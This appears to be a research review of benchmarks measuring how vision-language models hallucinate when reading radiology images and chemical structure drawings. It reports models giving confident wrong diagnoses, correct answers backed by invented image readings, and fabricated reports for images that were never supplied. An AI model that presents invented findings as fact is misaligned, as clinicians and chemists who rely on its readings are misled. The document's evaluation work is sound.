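| GPT-5.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 29.8 | 96.5 | 46.8 |
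| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2 | 95.7 | 20.8 | 97.2 | 43.0 |
| InternVL2 | 76.6 | 97.2 | 33.9 | 98.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3 | 83.2 | 65.0 | 98.8 | 80.2 |

LLaVA-NeXT's reported rate of severe errors can exceed its overall error rate because Wang and Li measured the two differently. The overall rates come from software that searches the answer for keywords, while the severity ratings mostly come from another model that reads the answer and catches subtler mistakes. Wang and Li, who both have training in clinical informatics, checked 250 of the results themselves.

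The rates for differential diagnosis are the weakest evidence of how well a model reads images. A good differential diagnosis includes conditions that the patient does not have, so if a model lists pneumonia as one possibility, a keyword search may count it as a fabrication. Wang and Li acknowledge that the question can encourage speculation. The descriptions are better evidence. The five models that write free text made at least one error in 82% to 97% of their descriptions.

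BiomedCLIP has the lowest overall rate, but it only compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports the ones that match. Because it doesn't write free text, it has fewer opportunities to invent anything. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL date from 2024, and Wang and Li ran them in a compressed form that may have affected their accuracy. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released in late 2025, are close to current models.

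Some models had particular trouble with normal X-rays. Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 89.1% of its answers about the 153 X-rays with no abnormal findings, and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. Wang and Li conclude that normal X-rays produce the most severe hallucinations, because 51.9% of the errors on them were severe, compared with 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. But when severe errors are counted as a share of all answers, only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate on normal X-rays.

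The models also tended to add common findings and miss rare ones. They fabricated lung opacity, a vague term for a pale area in the lung, in 29.6% of cases. They missed 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. Wang and Li say this fits a bias towards findings common in the training data. But a thin fracture line or the sliver of air in a pneumothorax is harder to see than a large pale area. The test also contained only 18 X-rays with a fracture and 21 with a pneumothorax.

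### Right answers from wrong readings

In the table above, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT do best on the yes/no questions, with errors in about 21% of their answers. The finding was present in 79% of the questions, so a model could match that error rate by always answering "yes" without looking at the images.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on present findings with its accuracy on absent ones. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Wang and Li report 50.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and 52.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 was wrong more often overall, but its balanced accuracy was 74.2%, so it was much better at telling present findings from absent ones.

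Multiple-choice questions allow other shortcuts. A model that misreads the image can still choose the right diagnosis by ruling out implausible options, using clues in the case description or guessing, and the benchmark will count the answer as correct.

In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on the Image Challenge, a multiple-choice quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and examined its explanations as well as its answers. GPT-4V chose the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for physicians. But 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation, and most of the flaws concerned the image. It therefore gave a correct answer with a sound explanation on only about 53% of the questions.

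A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, so a flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Such an explanation is still a problem for a doctor who relies on it to decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

GPT-4V is now three years old, and later models give better explanations. In a study of questions from the Japanese radiology board exam, radiologists rated the legitimacy of responses from OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly higher than that of responses from GPT-4 Turbo, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. But accuracy on the exam was weak evidence of image reading, since o3 answered 67% of the questions correctly without the images and 72% with them.

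### Finding the step that failed

To separate the causes of hallucination, Chang and colleagues use separate questions in MedHEval to test for errors about the image, medical knowledge and the patient's context. The results show which kinds of question a model answers poorly, but a model may get a knowledge question wrong because it misread the image.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, make the model write out its steps so that they can check each one. The model describes the image, states the relevant medical knowledge, combines the two and then answers. The benchmark has 7,031 questions, compared with 15,976 in MedHEval, and each comes with reference steps. For a question about which type of MRI scan produced a picture of a brain, the reference steps are that the fluid in the picture is bright, that fluid looks bright on T2-weighted scans and dark on T1-weighted ones, and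 that the scan is therefore T2-weighted.

The researchers then replace one of the model's steps with the reference version and let the model continue from there. If a correct description of the image turns a wrong answer into a right one, the error was probably in the model's own description. They also supply the correct description before rating the model's medical knowledge, so that one early mistake doesn't count twice.

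All 11 models made errors most often when describing the image. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, had average error rates of 25.8% for description, 4.0% for knowledge and 2.3% for reasoning.

On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, supplying the correct description raised accuracy by an average of 15.5 percentage points, while supplying the correct knowledge raised it by 4.6. On the harder MedXpertQA, the description raised accuracy by 13.8 points and the knowledge by 33.4. A lack of medical knowledge was therefore the bigger obstacle on MedXpertQA, but not on VQA-RAD.

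The same data show that models newer than GPT-4V also reach right answers from wrong descriptions. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B got 21.4% of the answers wrong, but 47.8% of its descriptions contained errors. Even if every wrong answer came with a wrong description, the model must have given a right answer with a wrong description on at least 26.4% of the questions. This is about a third of its right answers, close to the share that Jin and colleagues found for GPT-4V, although the two teams judged flaws differently. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives a minimum of 5.9%, averaged over all four sets of questions.

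The weak point of ClinHallu is its reference steps. A Qwen model wrote them, and another Qwen model checked that they had the right format and supported the correct answer, but not that the descriptions matched the images. A reference description written to support an answer may reveal that answer, which would make the gains from replacement look too large. Two evaluators with medical backgrounds checked the automatic judge on a tenth of the questions and agreed with 91.7% of its verdicts on the descriptions.

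*Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) separately tests four steps in a radiologist's work: recognising the part of the body, finding a lesion, describing its features and naming the disease. It uses PET/CT scans from cancer patients, which combine a CT scan of the anatomy with a map of how strongly each tissue absorbs a radioactive tracer. For each step, the model receives an image and a statement and has to decide whether they are consistent.

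The team took true statements from 12,500 studies at a Vietnamese hospital and altered some of them to make false ones. For example, they replaced the size of a lesion with a very different value, or denied an abnormality that the report describes. This produced 1,011,847 pairs of images and statements, but 97% of them concern only the part of the body.

Models are scored by F1, which combines the share of false statements a model catches with the share of its rejections that are right, and has a maximum of 1. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.98 on parts of the body, 0.73 on lesions, 0.69 on their features and 0.71 on diseases.

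The last two scores are for steps in which half of the dataset's statements are false. A model that rejected every statement without looking at the scan would catch all the false ones, and half of its rejections would be right, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. If the tested sample had the same balance, GPT-4o did barely better than that in these steps.

A low score can partly reflect how the images are presented. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B PET and CT images separately, it scored 0.20 on lesion features. It scored 0.62 when they overlaid the two, which is how cancer doctors normally view them.

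Plausible text also misled the models. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues added an explanation supporting the statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of the false statements when there was no explanation, 70% when a clinician had written one, and 96% when a language model had. The team suspects that the clinicians' explanations were more persuasive because they resembled the medical reports in the model's training data. If so, a mistaken note in a patient's file could make a model less likely to notice what the scan shows.

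### How models compare with radiologists

Most of these benchmarks use images and answers that have been available to researchers for years. VQA-RAD dates from 2018, and PathVQA, another of the sets in ClinHallu, dates from 2020. A model may have been trained on them, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

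Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) kept the cases in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* private for this reason. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two radiologists selected 50 difficult ones: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Each had a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The models and the human readers had to name the diagnosis without a list of options, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

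Four board-certified radiologists scored 83% on average, and four trainees scored 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average response time from about 10 seconds to 66, but its score rose only from 25% to 26%.

Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and sorted the errors into types. In one X-ray, the lower end of the tube from the left kidney had ballooned into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this. It confidently reported cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it described signs of overinflated lungs but concluded that the chest X-ray was normal. They give examples of each type but no counts, so the study doesn't show how common each type is.

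The gap between models and radiologists soon narrowed. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, repeated the test in November 2025 with the same cases and prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the API, making it the first general model to beat the trainees. The test has only 50 cases, so a few answers can shift the score noticeably, and the three API runs ranged from 52% to 60%.

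A larger second version, RadLE 2.0, tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases. The models and radiologists also state how confident they are and can answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

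A wrong answer given with full confidence cancels out a right one, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. A reader who answered every case with full confidence and got three quarters of them right would score about 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models and came close to the radiologists. The remaining gap in scores is therefore largely due to models answering when they should have declined. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

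The problem also appears on easier images. Wang and Li asked each model to state its confidence, and Qwen2-VL gave a confidence of 100% for 89% of its answers. Of these answers, 73.6% contained an error. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy, but still too unreliable to use as a safety check.

Models have matched radiologists on other tests. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate as two senior radiologists on 95 quiz questions from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Datta and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the exam format, since their readers had to produce a diagnosis themselves. Their cases were also deliberately hard, so neither result gives an error rate for everyday scans.

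Both RadLE tests measure only part of what a radiologist does. In the first version, readers saw a single image with no clinical history. In a hospital, a radiologist scrolls through every slice, compares the scan with earlier ones and knows why another doctor ordered it. With single images, human readers lack this information, but the models also don't have to find one abnormal slice among hundreds.

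### Medical models against general ones

Most medical VLMs are general models trained further on medical images and text. Several tests seem to show that this further training increases hallucinations. *MedVH* (2024) compared seven models on five tasks and found that the medically fine-tuned ones lacked robustness. On the disease statements in Med-StepBench, the medical model LLaVA-Med scored 0.42, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. In RadLE 2.0, the medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

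These comparisons don't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of model size and age. The medical models are mostly small and open, while the general models that beat them are often large commercial ones with far more training. Isolating the effect of medical training requires comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from.

Comparisons of medical models with general ones favour the medical models more often than not. Yang and colleagues found errors in 52.2% of the image descriptions by Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in 65.9% of those by the original. Lingshu's answers were also 10 percentage points more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues found LLaVA-Med slightly better than the general LLaVA-7B at recognising parts of the body, lesions and their features, but clearly worse at recognising diseases, scoring 0.42 compared with LLaVA-7B's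 0.57.

General models can catch up with medically trained ones within one or two generations. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller general model, made errors in 52.0% of its descriptions, about the same as the medical model Lingshu. It answered 64.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.7% for Lingshu. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model from 2025 will hallucinate less than a general one from 2026.

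Yang and colleagues also trained a general model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical questions in several ways. Training on all the reasoning steps reduced the share of image descriptions with errors on VQA-RAD from 32.3% to 22.6%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the training steps and the reference steps came from the same source, so the model may have partly learned to match their style. Training on the medical knowledge without the image descriptions raised the share of descriptions with errors on PathVQA from 34.7% to 44.8%. Medical training can therefore increase or reduce hallucination, depending on whether it also teaches the model to describe the image.

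## Tests on chemical structure diagrams

OpenAI reported that GPT-4V misidentified drawings of drugs, but didn't say how often. Chemistry benchmarks give error rates. A drawn molecule usually has one correct reading, so a program can compare the model's answer with the reference atom by atom. Unlike scores in tests on scans, the result doesn't depend on which findings a radiologist chose to mention.

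### Scoring a molecule

The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its canonical SMILES string is identical to the reference.

Aspirin shows how strict exact match is. Its SMILES string is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. The lower-case letters are the six carbon atoms of a benzene ring, and two groups are attached to neighbouring corners of that ring: an acetoxy group, CC(=O)O, and an acid group, C(=O)O. If a model puts the acid group one corner further round but reads everything else correctly, it writes CC(=O)Oc1cccc(C(=O)O)c1. This is a valid molecule with the same formula as aspirin, C9H8O4, so counting atoms would not reveal the error. But it is a different substance, so the answer scores zero under exact match.

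Exact match also gives no credit to a string unrelated to the drawing. It scores a misreading, such as the moved acid group, the same as a hallucination, such as a chlorine atom that isn't in the drawing. Exact-match scores therefore measure how often a model is wrong overall, but not how often it hallucinates.

Researchers often add a similarity score to measure how far off an answer is. A program lists the small patterns of atoms in each molecule, called its fingerprint, and computes the Tanimoto similarity, which runs from 0 to 1:

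T = shared patterns / (patterns in A + patterns in B − shared patterns)

A simple fingerprint records each kind of atom and each atom together with its immediate neighbours. Aspirin has 17 of these patterns, the misread version has 18, and they share 15, so their similarity is 15 / (17 + 18 − 15), or 0.75. The similarity is high because both groups are intact and only the place where one of them joins the ring has changed. A fingerprint that reaches one atom further out includes more of the ring and gives a similarity below 0.5. The same error can therefore look minor or serious, depending on the fingerprint.

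A system can also have a high average similarity and still get many molecules wrong. Wang and colleagues compare several systems on turning images of molecules into SMILES, including two specialist tools, MolScribe and DECIMER. MolScribe had an average similarity of 0.98 but got only 66% of the molecules exactly right. DECIMER had a slightly lower average similarity, 0.97, but got 78% exactly right.

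In its developers' tests, the larger version of MolSight had an average fingerprint similarity of 0.999 and an exact-match score of 83%. About one molecule in six was wrong, and the wrong answers must have had an average similarity of about 0.99, so most of the errors must involve details that barely affect the fingerprint. Wedge bonds are a likely candidate, because many fingerprints exclude them by default, so two mirror-image molecules have a similarity of 1.

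A third method compares the atoms and bonds directly, as a graph. The graph can include features that SMILES cannot represent, such as some of the dashed bonds chemists draw to metal atoms. This method is the most complete check, but it can reject answers that a chemist would accept.

### Patent drawings and journal drawings

Specialist tools can appear highly accurate on older benchmarks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MolRecBench-Wild* that two such tools, MolGrapher and MolParser, exceed 90% exact match on collections made mostly of patent drawings. These drawings tend to be clean and similar, with plain backgrounds and ordinary bonds.

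For a harder test, the team collected 5,029 drawings from 820 recent papers in seven chemistry journals. MolGrapher's score fell to 20.33%.

The team labelled each drawing for 37 possible difficulties. Eighteen are visual, such as blur, a coloured background, crossing bonds or an arrow that runs into the molecule. The other 19 are chemical, such as electric charges, wavy bonds, polymers, and groups whose position on a ring is deliberately unspecified. About 93% of the drawings have at least one label, and 42% have labels of both types. GTR-Mol-VLM, a VLM trained to recognise molecules, became less accurate as the number of labels rose, and its accuracy fell sharply when visual and chemical difficulties occurred together.

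The drawings are not a random sample of what journals print. The team removed about 1,500 of 6,548 candidates to spread the rest more evenly across levels of difficulty. The removals can't explain most of the fall. Even if MolScribe had read every removed drawing correctly, its score on the simplified graph test below would have risen only from 34% to about 50%.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The SMILES column covers only drawings that SMILES can express. The simplified graph test compares atoms and common bond types, and the full graph test adds unusual bonds and brackets.

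| Model | Type | SMILES | Simplified graph | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | Specialist | 41.05 | 34.47 | – |
| GTR-Mol-VLM | VLM trained for this task | 40.43 | 35.22 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General VLM | 30.06 | 15.67 | 13.04 |
| Mathpix | Commercial document reader | 27.88 | – | – |
| InternVL3.5 | General VLM | 25.60 | 6.88 | 3.08 |
| DECIMER v2.2 | Specialist | 22.84 | – | – |
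| GPT-5 | General VLM | 19.68 | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| ChemDFM-X | Chemistry VLM | 9.75 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | General VLM | 7.94 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| ChemVLM | Chemistry VLM | 4.79 | – | – |

The best specialists beat every general model, but even MolScribe got well over half of the molecules wrong. Another specialist, DECIMER, scored below both Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3.5. The two VLMs with broad chemistry training, ChemDFM-X and ChemVLM, did worse than GPT-5. GTR-Mol-VLM did far better than either, which suggests that a model needs training on this task rather than on chemistry in general.

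Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have a clear advantage over other VLMs. The graph scores largely support this. The SMILES scores support it less well, because InternVL3.5, which the team does not class as a reasoning model, beat four of the five reasoning models.

The graph scores probably understate how well some models read diagrams. Chemists usually draw a benzene ring with alternating single and double bonds, although all six bonds are equivalent. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled all six as "aromatic", the chemical term for such bonds. This was chemically correct, but the graph test marked it wrong because the labels differed from the drawing. Canonical SMILES removes this difference, which may be one reason Gemini's score falls by half between the first two columns.

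In one drawing, DECIMER misread the abbreviation "Ph", for a phenyl group, as "Pb", the symbol for lead, so a one-letter error produced a different molecule. DECIMER also added three-dimensional information that the molecule does not have. The drawing contained wedges, but this molecule is identical to its mirror image, so they don't affect its identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3.5 read the same drawing correctly. General models may have an advantage here if they have learned from text that phenyl groups are common in such molecules and lead atoms are rare, although a single example can't establish this.

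That same expectation could cause an error if a chemist really had drawn a lead atom.

The prompt for the SMILES test allowed models to report that an image was unreadable instead of guessing. The published accuracy scores don't show how many failures were such reports and how many were wrong molecules.

The reference structures may be biased because the team's own recognition software drafted them. People with chemistry training corrected the drafts in at least two rounds of checks, but any mistakes they missed would favour tools that make the same mistakes. GTR-Mol-VLM comes from an overlapping group of researchers, so its narrow lead on the simplified graph test is weak evidence that it performs better.

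### From molecules to whole reactions

Someone building a chemical database usually needs records of reactions as well as single molecules. A reaction record includes the starting materials, product and conditions, which papers often spread across one crowded figure. *RxnExBench* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs could extract complete records from 266 such figures, which contain 3,565 reactions.

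Of these figures, 176 are screening tables, which report nearly the same reaction run many times with changes to the solvent, catalyst or temperature. The other 90 are substrate scopes, in which the starting materials vary and the conditions stay mostly the same. Both types begin with a general scheme, and the rows or drawings below it show what changed in each reaction. A footnote may add that one reaction ran at a higher temperature.

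A record counts as correct only if every field checked is right. The easiest criterion covers the starting materials, products and reagents (other substances that take part in the reaction). The second adds the catalyst and solvent. The strictest covers ten fields, including temperature and time.

The score is again F1, which here combines precision (the share of the model's records that are correct) with recall (the share of the reactions in the figures that the model extracted correctly). The last two columns of the table show a second experiment, in which the researchers gave the models the correct SMILES for the drawn molecules. All values are percentages.

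| Reader | Easiest criterion | Strictest criterion | Easiest, structures supplied | Strictest, structures supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chemists | 91.33 | 81.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.16 | 6.81 | 42.67 | 15.29 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 19.81 | 5.35 | 36.73 | 10.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.47 | 8.86 | 36.70 | 15.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 30.04 | 14.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.00 | 25.25 | 4.57 |

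The human scores are averages for three chemists who had not worked on the reference answers. The chemists scored below 100% partly because some footnotes and abbreviations have more than one reasonable interpretation. Even so, they averaged 68 points higher than the best model on the easiest criterion.

The researchers picked figures that require a lot of reasoning and divided them into three levels. Level 1 figures can be read in order from top to bottom. Level 2 requires the reader to combine distant parts of the figure, and level 3 also requires chemical inference. Scores depend heavily on the level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score under the easiest criterion fell from 40.42% on level 1 to 15.24% on level 3. The chemists' score fell less, from 98.98% to 87.68%.

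The models sometimes omitted reactions. They usually reported the right number when each row or drawing described one reaction, but most reported far too few when a row or drawing described several. In those cases, even the best model, ByteDance's Doubao, reported the correct number only 60% of the time. A database built from the models' output would lack reactions without any sign that they were missing.

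The scoring is strict in most respects but may be slightly lenient about molecules. Sun and colleagues count two molecules as the same if their fingerprints from RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, have a similarity of exactly 1. With the default settings, these fingerprints ignore wedges and can be identical for two long carbon chains of different lengths.

Specialised systems did not do better on this task. MerMaid and ChemEAGLE, both designed to extract reactions from chemistry papers, scored 4.31% and 0.36% on the easiest criterion. MolScribe and GTR-Mol-VLM lead at reading single molecules, but the top general VLMs are better at assembling a whole record.

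The results are somewhat dated. The newest models in the test are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all released between February and April 2026. The test does not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models released since the summer. GPT-4o got almost nothing right and GPT-5.5 reached 23%, so a newer model could score much higher, but these scores are not enough to estimate its error rate.

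### Why correct structures are not enough

Sun and colleagues found a wrong molecular structure in 75.51% of the extraction errors. But when they supplied the correct structures, the best scores rose only to 42.67% on the easiest criterion and 15.88% on the strictest. They conclude that reasoning, not molecule recognition, is the main remaining obstacle.

These results are compatible because one record can contain several errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had a wrong structure in 84.7% of its wrong records, but the structure was the only type of error in 27.5% of them. Correcting the structures alone could therefore have fixed at most 27.5% of the wrong records, because the rest had missing fields or wrong text.

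A second reason is that the researchers supplied SMILES only for molecules drawn in full in the figure, and a reader often has to work out others. For example, a general scheme may show a starting material with an "R" attached, while the drawing below shows only the finished product, with a methyl group in that position. The model has to infer that R stands for methyl and substitute it into the starting material. If it attaches the methyl group in the wrong place, the recorded structure is wrong even if the model read every drawn bond correctly. The 75.51% therefore includes failures of inference as well as misreadings.

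A model can also write a structure incorrectly when it has no drawing to misread. *MolLangBench*, by Cai, Bai and colleagues, tested models on recognising parts of molecules, editing molecules and generating them from written instructions. GPT-5 scored 86.2% on recognition and 85.5% on editing, but only 43.0% on generation. The benchmark covers molecules given as strings, images and graphs, and these scores do not separate the three formats, so 86.2% is not a rate for reading drawings. The generation score is relevant because a model that often produces the wrong molecule from a written description may also write the wrong SMILES for a drawing it has read correctly.

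The size of the improvement in RxnExBench is less certain than it appears in the table. Sun and colleagues supplied the structures for only a subset of the figures, but their baseline scores are identical to those for the full set. GPT-5.5's recall with structures supplied is 41.78%, which no whole number of reactions out of 3,565 can produce. The two sets of scores therefore seem to come from different sets of reactions, so the reported gains are too large if the subset is easier than the rest and too small if it is harder.

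"Reasoning" is also a broad label for the remaining errors. Matching a tiny superscript in a table to the right footnote is partly a visual task, and so is working out which yield belongs to which drawing. The experiment shows that models need more than correct molecules, but not that their remaining errors come from the language model rather than the image encoder.

### The same question as a picture and as text

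Another way to separate reading from reasoning is to ask the same question once as a picture and once as text. If misreading is the main problem, models should do better on the text version.

*ChemVTS-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 445 questions from Chinese high-school chemistry exams. The picture version presents the whole question as an image, while the text version gives the wording as text and the molecules as SMILES. GPT-5 averaged 66.29% on the picture set and 81.05% on the text set, and the other five models also did better on text.

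However, only 95 of the picture questions also have a text version, partly because SMILES can't represent structures such as crystal lattices. The published percentages imply that structural chemistry, the hardest category for most of the models, made up 342 of the 445 picture questions but 39 of the 95 text questions. The models may therefore have scored higher on the text set simply because its questions were easier.

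The organic chemistry questions allow a fairer comparison between pictures and text, because the two sets should be almost the same. The percentages are consistent with 50 questions given as pictures and 49 given as text.

| Model | Organic questions as pictures (%) | Organic questions as text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.00 | 79.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.00 | 79.59 |
| Doubao 1.6 Vision | 88.00 | 79.59 |
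| Qwen3-VL | 72.00 | 67.35 |
| InternVL 3 | 50.00 | 48.98 |
| Llama 3.2 | 42.00 | 55.10 |

The advantage of text disappears for four of the six models. Each question accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little, but there is no sign here that text is generally easier. With a SMILES string, the model doesn't need to read the drawing, but it has to reconstruct the molecule from a line of characters, which it can also get wrong.

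The form of the question still affected individual answers. Huang and colleagues measured how often a model was right both times or wrong both times on the 95 questions available in both forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistent on 90.53% of them and GPT-5 on only 72.63%, which means GPT-5 got 26 questions right in one form and wrong in the other. A user who checks GPT-5's reading of a drawing by typing in the SMILES may get a different result and not know which to trust.

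Huang and colleagues also report that visual errors were the most common type when models received only pictures. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a Doubao model sorted the errors, following instructions that linked phrases such as "in the figure", combined with words such as "misidentified", to visual errors. A chemistry mistake in an answer that mentions the figure could therefore be counted as a visual error. The sorting agreed with human judgement on all 30 examples the team checked, but that is a small sample.

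A model can score high on exam questions and still read chemical structures poorly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 40 models on 473 multiple-choice questions with images from US National Chemistry Olympiad exams. GPT-5 averaged 93.2% overall and roughly 90% on the questions with molecular structures. On MolRecBench-Wild, however, it wrote the correct SMILES for only 19.68% of drawings.

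The gap exists partly because the Olympiad images are cleaner than many journal drawings and each question offers four answers. A model may need to notice only one chemical group to choose between four molecules, but it needs every atom and bond to write the SMILES. The exams are also publicly available, so some models may have seen the questions during training.

Cui and colleagues removed the images without replacing them with text. OpenAI's o4-mini then fell from 87.7% to about 52% on local exams and 46% on national ones. It clearly used the images, but without them it still did about twice as well as random guessing. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, improved by 2.4 percentage points on the local exams without the images. The team suggests that images can distract a model that cannot interpret them well.

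When Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to work step by step, its accuracy rose from 48.3% to 74.6% on local exams and from 51.6% to 71.4% on national ones. The images and the encoder were the same, so the model must have failed to use some of the visual information it had under the first prompt. Stronger models gained almost nothing, probably because they reason step by step by default.

### Whether encoders lose the bonds

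Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to the image encoder, which they say loses information about which atoms share a bond. Rao and colleagues also attribute them to the encoder, and add that a language model's training data contains far more text about "aspirin" than about CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O, so even a correct SMILES string may fail to elicit what the model learned about the substance.

Both teams built systems to fix these problems. If the systems work, that would partly support the explanations, but each system changes several things at once, so it would be hard to tell which change helped.

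MolSight, from Wang and colleagues, adds two small modules to the general model Qwen3-VL. For each pair of visual tokens, the first module estimates the probability Â that a bond connects the atoms they contain. MolSight then takes the model's usual attention score, which sets how much one token draws on another, multiplies it by Â and subtracts a large penalty, C(1 − Â). As a result, tokens exchange information mainly when their atoms are bonded, however near or far apart those atoms are on the page.

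MolSight's exact-match score is 83%, far above the 1% that Wang and colleagues list for GPT-4o and higher than the scores of both MolScribe and DECIMER. But MolSight also receives a text version of the drawing, which lists the letters and lines with their positions. The researchers obtain the correct bonds for training from this text, so it contains much of the information that the encoder supposedly loses. The second module lets the visual tokens use the text directly. MolSight's score therefore shows that information about bonds is useful, but not how much of it the original encoder had lost.

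Training also explains part of the difference. The team fine-tuned MolSight on 95,000 molecules from PubChem, a public database, and tested it on 5,000 others from the same source. ChemMLLM-34B, an earlier VLM with chemistry training but without MolSight's modules, reached 56% in the same comparison. More than half of the gap between GPT-4o and MolSight may therefore come from chemistry training, although the models also differ in other ways.

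ChemVA, from Rao and colleagues, first cuts a reaction diagram into separate molecules. It then looks in each molecule for familiar groups and treats each group as a single unit, so a phenyl ring is one unit rather than six atoms and six bonds. To find which atom of the group carries each outside bond, it marks the points where the group joins the rest of the molecule and compares their directions from the group's centre with those in a stored template. In the aspirin example, this step should keep the acid group on the correct corner of the ring.

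ChemVA then converts the molecule to SMILES, looks up its names in PubChem and gives both to a language model. Rao and colleagues report 92.0% accuracy in recognising structures on a benchmark they built from graduate entrance exams. Nine language models improved by about 20 percentage points on average when used with ChemVA.

Those 20 points combine the benefits of better reading and of supplying names, so they do not show that the encoder caused the original errors. The names also add outside information and are available only for molecules listed in PubChem, which may not include a newly made compound in a research paper. A misreading that matches a known substance could also make matters worse, because the language model would then receive a familiar name for the wrong molecule.

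The MolRecBench-Wild results only partly fit the encoder explanation. The three best systems on that test all build a graph of the atoms and bonds, while DECIMER writes SMILES directly and scored much lower, which is consistent with this explanation. But MolGrapher also builds a graph, and it scored slightly below DECIMER.

GTR-Mol-VLM is the most informative case because it is a vision-language model. Its developers trained it to follow a molecule from atom to atom, and it came within one percentage point of MolScribe, the best specialist in the test. A VLM can therefore learn to recover bonds about as well as a specialist, so the much lower scores of general VLMs probably reflect their training more than any fixed limit of the design. Still, the best exact-match score of any of these systems on journal drawings was about 40%.

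## Experiments that remove or alter the image

To test how much a model's answer depends on the image, which a benchmark score does not show, researchers remove the image or change the part relevant to the question, then ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the image did not determine it.

Miah and colleagues asked InternVL3-38B, an open model, which structure a "large hypodense mass" (one that looks darker than its surroundings on CT) was growing from. The model named the pituitary gland whether it received the right scan, an unrelated picture or a blank image. The question already stated that there was a mass, so the model only had to name a plausible location.

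The same test works for molecules. Redrawing a solid wedge as a hashed one changes the @ signs in the correct SMILES string. A model that writes the same string for both drawings has not used the wedge.

Removing an image is a weaker test than altering it. A model might correctly identify the pituitary gland on the real scan and guess the same answer when shown a blank one, so one unchanged answer is weak evidence that it ignored the real scan. An alteration can make the original answer wrong, as mirroring a scan does when the question is about left and right. If the answer changes, the image had some effect, but the new answer can still be a misreading.

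### Questions about images that don't exist

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 questions that need an image, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to commercial models without the images. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. GPT-5 judged the replies, counting each as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

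Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report in the standard format. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

With no drawing to read, Gemini 3 Pro invented a molecule, working through the naming rules in four steps to arrive at (2R)-1-methylpyrrolidine-2-carboxylic acid. This is a possible substance, the amino acid proline with a methyl group on its nitrogen, and "2R" specifies one of its two mirror-image forms. A chemist who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect that the drawing was missing.

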